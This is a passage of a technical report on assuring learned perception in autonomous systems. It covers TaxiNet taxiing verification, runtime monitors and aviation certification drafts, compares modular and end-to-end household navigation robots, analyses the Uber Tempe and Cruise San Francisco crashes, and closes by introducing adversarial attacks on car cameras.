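The calculation assumes that errors in successive images are independent. But if low sun causes a wrong estimate, the sun will still be there in the next image. Suppose that whatever made the controller go straight on in the second step of the example is certain to do so again in the third. The probability of leaving the taxiway is then 27% × 20%, or about 5%, instead of 0.9%. The confusion matrix would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't record the order of the images.

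The equations for the Cessna show why the order matters so much. Suppose every position estimate is wrong by 9 metres. If the error is to the left or right at random in each image, then at ten images a second the errors largely cancel before the aircraft can respond, and it typically wanders less than a metre. If the error is always to the same side, the aircraft passes the 8-metre limit after about 12 seconds.

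Lighting is an obvious cause of such lasting errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft that was centred and straight, the paper lists the counts for four of the possible outputs. Among these, TaxiNet placed the aircraft on the centreline but turned to one side 4% of the time in bright conditions and 54% of the time in dark conditions.

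If half of all taxi runs take place in each condition, the average rate of this error is 29%, and a model that treats errors as independent gives ten in a row a probability of about 4 in a million. But on a dark run, the probability is 0.54¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Averaged over all runs, that is about one in a thousand, roughly 240 times the independent estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound on joint failures had a similar weakness.

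Engineers can correct for lighting by using a separate matrix for each condition, but only for conditions they have thought of and have enough images of. Skid marks or a dirty lens can also make errors persist. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their method assumes independent, representative images and a fixed distribution. Mitra and colleagues list how to treat successive images as an open problem for many methods in this field.

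The ten-attempt rule also depends on images failing independently. If each image has a 17.9% chance of failing the check, regardless of the others, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. In thick fog, all ten images may well fail for the same reason, though that would at least lead to a stop rather than a wrong turn.

### Asking which errors the aircraft can tolerate

The Cessna contract allows for lasting errors because it covers every possible sequence within the limit. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues took a similar worst-case approach in a second paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They assumed the network could output anything, then used a program to work out which outputs the system must exclude to stay safe. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning it excludes only outputs the system could not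 safely tolerate.

Their earlier model has five position classes and three heading classes, so there are 15 possible outputs. If the aircraft is centred and straight, all 15 are acceptable, because a later correct estimate can still bring it back. If it is right of the centreline and heading right, five of the 15 would make it turn further right and exceed the heading limit. If it is at the far right and heading right, only the five outputs that make it turn left are acceptable. Based on its measured error rates, TaxiNet has about a 20% probability of breaking the requirement in this last situation.

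Developers can use such a list to decide where the network needs more training images. They could also check the requirement during operation, but only if they knew the aircraft's true position, which the network is supposed to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generate a version that uses only the network's outputs. In a model this simple, the outputs determine the steering commands, and the commands determine how the aircraft moves from its known starting point. A real aircraft also slips and gets pushed by the wind, so calculating its position this way would become less reliable as it taxied. The output-only version also has to be at least as strict as the original, so it may stop the aircraft when nothing is wrong.

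### Proving safety for generated images

Katz and colleagues kept the network in the analysis and replaced the camera with a second network that generates images. They collected 10,000 images of a runway at Grant County International Airport from the X-Plane flight simulator and trained a generative adversarial network on them. This kind of network has a discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from the originals, and a generator, which is trained to make images that the discriminator misclassifies as originals.

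The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers between −1 and 1. These two numbers account for differences between images taken from the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the perception network's input gives one network with four inputs instead of 128. An engineer can state a range for each of the four, as with the inputs to ACAS Xu.

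The verifier divides the possible positions and headings into small cells. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a 128-by-128 grid for this problem. For each cell, the verifier calculates the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. It then uses the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft might reach next. If no chain of cells leads off the runway, the aircraft is safe. If a chain does lead off, the result is inconclusive, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

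Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to its centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce. To make the proof feasible, they had to shrink the camera images to 8 by 16 pixels and replace the original generator with a simpler one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) later reduced the overestimation that accumulates over time steps by treating several steps as one larger network.

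The value of the proof depends on how varied the generated images are. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the generator had no examples of other runways. A generator that makes too few kinds of image would also make the proof easier, since there would be less to check. One of the simpler generators that Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of this fault, so they measured how far each training image was from the closest image their generator could make. This measurement can reveal training images that the generator can't closely reproduce, but it can't detect conditions missing from the training data, such as other runways.

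*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* plots the position that the perception network estimates from different sources of images against the true position. This is closer to what matters for steering than a comparison of pixels, because images that differ in many pixels can still produce the same estimate, while a difference in a few important pixels can change the estimate greatly.

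Other researchers calculate the image from the geometry of the camera and the scene instead of using a learned generator. Mitra and colleagues report that one such method took about an hour for a synthetic road scene with up to 800 triangle edges. The assumptions behind this approach are easier to inspect than a generator's, but someone has to model everything that could affect the image.

### A monitor that can stop the aircraft

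Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes fail and add a runtime monitor that hands control to a fallback. The Simplex architecture applies this idea by combining an advanced controller that is not fully verified, a simple controller that is verified, and a switch between them. The switch must act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

For a taxiing aircraft, the simple controller might only brake. At 5 metres per second, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes 8.3 metres. If the aircraft is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it moves 1.4 metres sideways while stopping, so the monitor must act before it is 6.5 metres off the centreline. At 30 degrees, the monitor must act by 3.8 metres. If the brakes take a second to respond, the 30-degree limit falls to 1.3 metres, and the monitor would often stop an aircraft that was about to recover.

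Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, built a demonstration around Boeing's taxiing system. The company's slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), list the goals as keeping the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and minimising unnecessary stops on the runway. An aircraft stopped on a runway can itself be a hazard. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) describes the same conflict between safety and disruption for autopilots, where recovery controllers are safe but likely to disrupt the flight.

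Some monitors in Collins Aerospace's design check the network's outputs for inconsistencies or impossible values. Others check the aircraft's actual state, such as its position on the runway. A network that is always off by 3 metres can pass the first kind of check every time, so the system needs an independent measurement of position. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes using several different monitors, along with formal tools that check the design and generate some of its critical components. The project's page on Assured Autonomy shows the monitors intervening after the team simulated a defect in the network.

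The demonstration shows that the design can handle that defect, but none of these descriptions gives a rate of missed failures or needless stops. The slides also raise a more basic doubt about whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. If simple code could locate the centreline reliably, the aircraft wouldn't need TaxiNet. But the monitor has an easier job, because it only has to detect whether the aircraft is close to the edge. A satellite position accurate to 2 metres may be too coarse for smooth steering but good enough for the monitor.

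### What certification would require

Existing aviation standards call for engineers to trace each part of the code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for TaxiNet's weights, so regulators and standards bodies are working on other kinds of evidence.

In Europe, this is the job of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a September 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a learned system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. For TaxiNet, that domain might specify certain airports, daylight and a dry surface. Developers must also control how they collect, select and label data, and show that the data represent the domain. They must define requirements, test robustness, track versions and monitor performance in service. Users and authorities need an explanation of the system's purpose, assumptions and limits.

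All of this provides evidence about the images the developers used and the process they followed, as a substitute for the missing definition of every valid image. That evidence might not reveal errors that persist from one image to the next unless the developers also test whole taxi runs.

EASA published its first proposal for detailed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, where each training example has a correct answer, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without such answers. It leaves reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), knowledge-based systems, hybrid AI and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in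 the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

The agency's non-binding guidance is ahead of its rules. EASA (2026) invited comments until August on a draft that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a human present. The 2024 issue covered only systems that assist people or work alongside them.

Industry is writing a matching technical standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft from August 2025. The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need, which engineers assess as a single unit. TaxiNet and the code that prepares its images would fit this definition well. The standard sets a new development process for the constituent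 and leaves the conventional process and rules for the rest of the aircraft unchanged.

The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the system goes into use, so it would exclude a network that keeps learning in flight, like the one that adjusted the commands on NASA's F-15. It also excludes parts that need assurance level A or B. Aviation's levels run from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for parts whose failure has no effect on safety. Existing practice can allow a lower level for a part if an independent part of the system catches its failures, which gives developers another reason to add a monitor.

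Supervised learning doesn't strictly require a narrow output. Developers could train a network to map images directly to steering angles using recordings of human pilots, as NVIDIA did with drivers, but they would still have to define a correct steering angle.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. In late 2026, *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

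## Household robots: a modular stack against a single network in real homes

A fair comparison between a modular stack and an end-to-end controller requires both to do the same job on the same robot. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022; published in *Science Robotics* in 2023) reports such a comparison in six homes. The modular system found the requested object in 90% of trials and the end-to-end network in 23%. The abstract contrasts that 23% with 77% in simulation, but the two figures come from different networks.

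### Looking for a couch in an unfamiliar home

The robot starts in a home it has no map of and must find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, TV or bed. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. A trial succeeds if the robot stops within a metre of the right kind of object, after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. The team used a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera. They used its LiDAR only to track the robot's position and detect collisions.

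The study compared a "classical", a "modular" and an end-to-end system. The classical and modular systems are nearly identical. Both build a semantic map, a floor plan of 5-centimetre squares that records obstacles, explored areas and the location of each kind of object. A segmentation network marks which pixels in the colour image belong to, for example, a couch, and the depth image gives their position in the room. Once the requested object appears on the map, a conventional planner steers the robot to it.

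The two systems differ only in how they explore before that. The classical system goes to the nearest edge of the explored area, whatever object it is looking for. In the modular system, a second network uses the map and the object's name to choose where to explore.

The end-to-end network replaces the map, the exploration method and the planner. It takes the colour and depth images, a segmentation network's output and the robot's position, and outputs the next move. It is a version of Habitat-Web, which had the best score on a leading simulation benchmark at the time.

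The systems also differed in how they were trained. The segmentation network in the classical and modular systems had already been trained on a public collection of labelled photographs. The exploration network learned by trial and error in simulated home layouts, with a reward for getting closer to the object. It picks a place to go only once every 25 steps, so it has far fewer decisions to learn. The end-to-end network learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in simulation, about 20 million moves, which took three days on 128 graphics processors. Its full training then added 150 million steps of trial and error.

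### Which end-to-end network fell from 77% to 23%?

To give the end-to-end design its best chance, Gervet and colleagues built four versions and tried each of them ten times in one home.

| Version | Success in simulation | Successes in one real home |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark's camera settings, segmentation trained on simulated images | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| 2. Same, with the robot's own camera settings | 71% | 0 of 10 |
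| 3. Same as 2, with segmentation trained on real photographs | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| 4. Same as 3, without the trial-and-error stage | 48% | 3 of 10 |

Every change that lowered the score in simulation left the real result the same or improved it. Ten trials are too few to rank neighbouring versions, but a developer who trusted the simulator would clearly have picked the wrong network. The version that scored 77% in simulation never found the object in the one home where the team tried it. Version 4 scored 48% in simulation and succeeded in 14 of 60 trials (23%) across all six homes.

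The modular system's success rate rose from 81% in simulation to 90% in the homes, and the classical system's rose from 78% to 80%. The benchmark counted only 733 of the modular system's 1,093 simulated trials as successes, or 67%. The team got 81% by adding 157 trials in which the robot had reached an object of the right kind that the benchmark's labels had missed. The correction seems reasonable, but the supplementary tables show it only for the modular system, so the simulated scores may not be strictly comparable.

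None of this changes the main result, because the gap between the modular system's 54 successes and the end-to-end network's 14 in the same 60 trials is so large. The modular system's advantage over the classical one is less certain. It succeeded in eight trials where the classical system failed, and the reverse happened in two. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. Most of the benefit over the end-to-end network therefore came from the parts that the classical and modular systems share.

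### What the semantic map hides

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end controller's failures in real homes to the difference between simulated and real images. They measured the effect of this difference by training segmentation networks on one kind of image and testing them on both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained in simulation scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end controller receives real images at every step, so its errors can accumulate over a trial.

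The exploration network receives a map instead of pixels. A couch appears on the map as a patch of marked squares, which looks much the same whether the couch is real or simulated. The network, which was trained in simulation, is therefore shielded from the difference between simulated and real images. The map also let the team swap in a segmentation network trained on photographs without retraining anything else, whereas the end-to-end controller needed new training after each swap.

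Chaplot, who co-wrote the study, had already argued for this advantage in his thesis, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), and had helped design the exploration network, so he had a stake in the result. But Batra, another co-author, had worked on Habitat-Web, which makes a deliberately weak baseline less likely.

The modular system has a map, and its vision never had to transfer from simulation because it was trained on real photographs. Version 4 of the end-to-end controller used the same segmentation network, but it also processed the raw colour images with layers trained only on simulated ones. Gervet and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an end-to-end controller that receives segmented images instead of colour ones, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the map and how much from keeping simulated pixels out of the training.

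### How the modular system failed

Five of the modular system's six failures came from the depth sensor. In three, noisy depth readings corrupted the map. For example, when the robot approached a door at an angle, the noise could fill in the doorway, and the planner then treated the room behind it as unreachable. Two more involved reflections from a TV screen. In the sixth failure, the robot ran out of steps before it found the toilet.

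The simulator did not expose this problem because its depth readings were perfect. In simulation, segmentation errors caused more than half of the modular system's failures, but they caused none in the homes. The semantic map protects later modules from unfamiliar pixels, but a depth error can still appear in it as a wall that doesn't exist. An engineer can at least look at the map and see the blocked door. The team had no similar intermediate output to inspect when the end-to-end controller drove past a toilet it had apparently detected, or circled the same kitchen. The controller also exceeded the collision limit in 18 of its 46 failures.

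Other modular systems have done both better and worse. In *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (Krantz, Gervet and colleagues, 2023), the system had to find the particular object shown in a photograph and succeeded in 88% of real trials across a home and an office. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), a four-legged Spot robot searched for 11 kinds of object in a university building and succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with 53.9% in simulation. Likely causes include glass walls that the sensors missed, the short range of the depth camera, and a list of room types that didn't fit the building.

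The detector can also largely determine whether the robot succeeds. A wheeled robot in *Learning Modular Policy for Multi-Floor Object Navigation* (2026) found its target in 2 of 15 office trials. After the developers fine-tuned its perception on data from the same office, it succeeded in all 15. This shows that one part can be repaired without changing the others, but it also means that the 90% in the six homes depended on a detector that could already recognize beds and couches. A robot sent to find a robotic arm or a white shelf, as in that office, may do much worse.

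### End-to-end controllers that do transfer

A year after the six-home study, a group led by the Allen Institute for AI nearly eliminated the drop in success between simulation and reality, without using a map. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to imitate the shortest path to each object, which a program can calculate because it has the full layout of the simulated house. The network drove the same type of robot using only colour images. A follow-up, *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), replaced imitation with trial and error. The table shows success at finding objects with a Stretch. The simulated scores with a detector assume perfect detection, while the real robot used an ordinary detector.

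| System | Simulation | Real homes or rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Gervet and colleagues, end-to-end version 4 | 48% | 23% |
| SPOC | 55% | 50% |
| SPOC with a separate detector | 85% | 83% |
| PoliFormer | 85.5% | 83% |
| PoliFormer with a separate detector | 95.5% | 89% |

These results weaken the claim that an end-to-end controller needs a readable map to work outside the simulator. But Zeng and colleagues ran only 18 trials per version on this robot, too few to show that the two designs are now equal. With 15 successes in 18, the true success rate could be from about 59% to 96%. On a second type of robot, PoliFormer succeeded in 80% of 15 trials.

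The number of demonstrations doesn't explain the improvement, since SPOC had about 90,000 per task, hardly more than Habitat-Web's 80,000. SPOC's experiments in simulation suggest that variety mattered more. With 100,000 demonstrations, success rose from 43.5% to 57% when they came from 10,000 generated houses instead of 100. The image encoder, which condenses each picture into a set of numbers, had an even larger effect. Replacing an older encoder with a newer one raised success from about 20% to 55%.

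Training on more demonstrations then helped little. Zeng and colleagues trained SPOC on 2.3 million of them, and it reached only a 60% success rate. PoliFormer needed roughly 700 million steps of trial and error in 150,000 simulated houses, about 35 times as many steps as version 4 had in its demonstrations. Adding a separate detector then gave PoliFormer just one more success in 18 trials, compared with six more for SPOC. Training on a large enough scale seems to have replaced most of what the detector contributed.

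PoliFormer's encoder was pretrained on a large image collection, and Zeng and colleagues kept its weights fixed during training in simulation, which they consider important for transfer. Because this training can't adapt the encoder to simulated images, the encoder serves part of the semantic map's purpose. But an engineer can't read a couch's position from the encoder's output, so keeping the encoder separate helps much more with training the system than with checking it.

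Smaller tests since then have had mixed results. In *Beyond Transformers* (2026), a four-legged robot with an end-to-end controller found objects in 41 of 50 trials, though these were ten combinations of start and target in one indoor setting, each repeated five times. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a controller using only colour images reached a given point in 60% of indoor trials and 40% of outdoor ones, with ten trials altogether. It collided with obstacles unlike those in its training, such as a small kerb.

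### Large models that follow instructions

Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, large networks that learn from images and text as well as recorded robot movements. Some learn mostly from recordings of real robots instead of in a simulator. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), ViNT used more than 100 hours of such recordings in 2023, and the later OmniVLA used about 10,000 hours of navigation data. Both models output waypoints, so other software still has to drive the robot to each one.

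Direct comparisons with the six-home study are hard to find. *GG-Nav* (2026) notes that InternVLA-N1, the strongest learned model in its comparison, was built mainly to follow route instructions and doesn't natively support searching for a category of object. NavFoM, the model in *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025), searched for objects in 30 real trials and improved on an earlier model. But the test space was only 5 metres square, while some targets in the six homes were more than 13 metres away. Training NavFoM took about 8 million navigation samples and 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

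A modular stack still did much better than a single network in a 2026 test of instructions such as "exit the room and continue until you reach the sink". Wang, Sheng and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, gave two systems the same 100 instructions in ten real places, from a library to a garden. JanusVLN, a single network built on a 7-billion-weight model, takes images from one colour camera and outputs moves. Its success rate fell from 61% in simulation to 22% in the real places. CLASH uses learned models to pick waypoints and conventional software to map the surroundings and drive. Its success rate fell from 66% to 51%. JanusVLN hit something in 51% of its trials and CLASH in 7%.

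The architecture alone doesn't explain this result. CLASH also had a panoramic camera, a LiDAR and a language model with 72 billion weights. Wang and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't separate the design from the sensors and the driving software. A LiDAR would probably have prevented many of JanusVLN's collisions too, if its developers had found a way to use the readings. CLASH's collisions all involved stairs below its LiDAR's scanning height. CLASH also failed all ten instructions that told the robot to go somewhere and then come back, while JanusVLN completed two of them.

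## Two robotaxi crashes: failures between the parts

Errors passed from part to part made Gervet and colleagues' household robot fail a few trials, but they have had much worse results on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on and dragged her about six metres. Both the Uber and Cruise cars had modular stacks, and investigators published much of what the parts passed to each other in the final seconds.

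### Tempe, second by second

The accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Volvo SUV with a LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras, travelling at about 20 metres per second (72 km/h) at night. Its perception software tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

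The prediction software then estimated the object's path from its label and its earlier positions, called its tracking history. The label determined the object's goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of following that lane. But the software gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary, and whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

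| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | The radar estimated a speed |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR) | Stationary | The object counted as new, with no known speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The label changed, so the history was lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | A new history began, and the label supplied a goal |
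| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Along the next lane or stationary | Each change erased the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The history was lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | The label supplied a goal |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The planner prepared to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software detected an emergency and held back the brakes |
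| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounded, and the car planned to slow gradually |

Perception was at fault because it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the sensors had detected her in plenty of time. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved more than four metres sideways between the first detection and 2.5 seconds before impact. By then the prediction software had only a tenth of a second of usable history, in which she would have moved 14 centimetres. It followed its design for a newly detected bicycle and predicted that she would stay in her lane. The earlier history, which could have corrected this prediction, had been lost at the interface between perception and prediction.

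The planner's choice was reasonable for the input it received. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it received a stationary object partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer right around it. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered in the direction she was going.

### One second without braking

Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The concern was understandable, because other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in a year and a half. When a situation required unusually hard or sudden braking, the software therefore treated it as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began.

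After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber's limits also made a collision look harder to avoid than it was. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The police calculated that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even with a braking delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit Herzberg at about half the actual impact speed of 63 km/h.

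### The operator and the company

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

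These causes are separate from the lost tracking history, but they help explain why nothing compensated for it. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months earlier. Fortune (2019) reported that it also had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Its emergency design relied on an attentive operator, although people tend to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. This backup becomes less reliable when the main system seems reliable, so it doesn't fit the independence assumption in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof.

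The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that both systems could run together.

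### San Francisco: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate its crash and published the analysis with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). A pedestrian crossed against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane, and stopped in front of a Nissan in the next lane. The Cruise car had been tracking her for more than half a minute. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route.

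The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the published timelines and shows that the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent within a second. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car began to brake only in the last quarter of a second, when it detected something in the space ahead, and it hit her at 30 km/h.

The collision detection software then had to choose a response based on the type of object, the point of impact and the likely severity. This part of the design was more cautious than Uber's because it treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person. But the software took the point of impact from the latest tracking data. The pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from its LiDARs, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the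 next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her at the side of the car.

As a result, the software recorded a side impact. After this supposed side impact, its rules required the car to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a wrong label on the stored map made the software reject the position as a stopping place. The car began to move again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

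The car reached 12 km/h with the pedestrian underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't track them. Her body interfered with a wheel, and the difference in wheel speeds eventually caused the car to stop. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the software had interpreted the difference as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without this second misdiagnosis, the pull-over could have continued for up to 30 metres and injured her more severely.

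Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The components worked as Cruise had designed them, apart from the error in the map. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate before moving again.

### Could the Cruise car have avoided her?

Cruise wrote in its own summary that the car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent said more cautiously that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided any contact by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the car's lane at that moment, so it had no time to detect her there. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, and a computer should need much less time than that to react.

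Koopman considers the earlier collision a clear warning that the software should have used. He also criticises the car for accelerating from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. A learned prediction model had correctly forecast that she would be out of the way in time, but he points out that California requires drivers to slow down or take other action for people in a crosswalk. He recommends treating the company-commissioned reports as the account most favourable to Cruise, since it was trying to win back its permits.

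Cruise also had organisational failings. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but the software had already started moving it without waiting for them. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged this design. The company then failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permits. Koopman thinks this failure to disclose, which did not contribute to the injury, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

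### Categories without doubts

In both crashes, one part of the software reduced uncertain evidence to a single category, and the next part treated that category as a fact. Uber's prediction software assumed that anything classified as a bicycle would follow the lane. Cruise's collision response took "side impact" to mean that the car could pull over. Both cars had other evidence that could have cast doubt on the category. Uber's had Herzberg's earlier positions, and Cruise's had side-camera images and the track of a person who had just disappeared beside it.

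In each crash, the car followed a hand-written rule in a situation the rule's designers hadn't foreseen. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, and briefly suppressing the brakes can prevent needless emergency stops, but neither was safe in these situations. A learned rule could make a similar mistake if its training data contained no examples of a person lying under a car, so these crashes don't show that an end-to-end controller would have done better.

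### Keeping the history and the uncertainty

Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It also made the software account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and stopped suppressing emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much keeping the history alone would have helped.

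Passing uncertainty to the planner would address a related problem. Suppose Cruise's collision detector had reported a 90% probability of a side impact and a 10% probability of a frontal one. If dragging someone is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane, and pulling over after a frontal impact always drags someone, the car should stay where it is, even if the probability of a frontal impact is only 0.2%. This works only if the probabilities are realistic, because a tracker that gives a high probability to the wrong answer would still mislead the planner.

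More caution can also cause more unnecessary stops. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the one-second delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about busy roads at higher speeds.

Engineers also need to test the parts together. A collision detector may pass every test if it always receives accurate positions, and a predictor may work well as long as labels never change. Testing the whole car still isn't enough for rare events. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this collision software once every 10 to 100 million miles. According to Luu's notes, Cruise had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so it probably would not have discovered the problem through driving alone. Simulation can cover many more miles,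 but someone must first think of simulating a person on the ground in front of the car. Joint training could help perception preserve what the planner needs, but it would also depend on having suitable examples.

Uber's design dates from early 2018, and the company changed how it handled tracking history before resuming road tests that December. Cruise's collision software dates from 2021 to 2023. Newer modular stacks can preserve histories and pass on probabilities, so they don't necessarily share these faults.

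### What investigators could trace

The modular design also made these explanations possible. The NTSB could list each label and predicted path with its time. Exponent examined Cruise's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame and found the false side impact and the wrong map label. With a network that turned images directly into braking commands, investigators could still have replayed the recordings and changed parts of the images to see what affected the output, but they would have had no record of these intermediate steps.

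Knowing which part had failed also made it easier to fix. Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles and said the updated software would have kept the car still after it hit the pedestrian. Koopman argues for a broader rule that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

A record of interfaces has gaps too. The NTSB's timeline shows when each label changed, but not which features of the LiDAR data caused the change. Outside investigators also depend on the company to provide the data and help interpret it. Software logs can't resolve every question about the people involved, either. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the crash but couldn't establish exactly what the remote assistance team had seen that evening.

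## Attacks on a car's cameras: does fooling one part move the car?

Nobody was trying to deceive the software in Tempe or San Francisco, but an attacker can cause perception errors on purpose, for example by sticking a printed pattern on a stop sign. The harm depends partly on how the rest of the car responds to the error.

An attacker who has a vision network's weights can adjust part of an image until the network's answer is wrong. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. To a person, the change may look like a few stickers or some dirt. On a real road, the pattern has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. An attacker without the weights of the car's network can design the pattern on a similar public network and hope that it also works on the car's.

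*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. But a car that misses a sign in some images may still stop for it.

### Stop signs that the network missed

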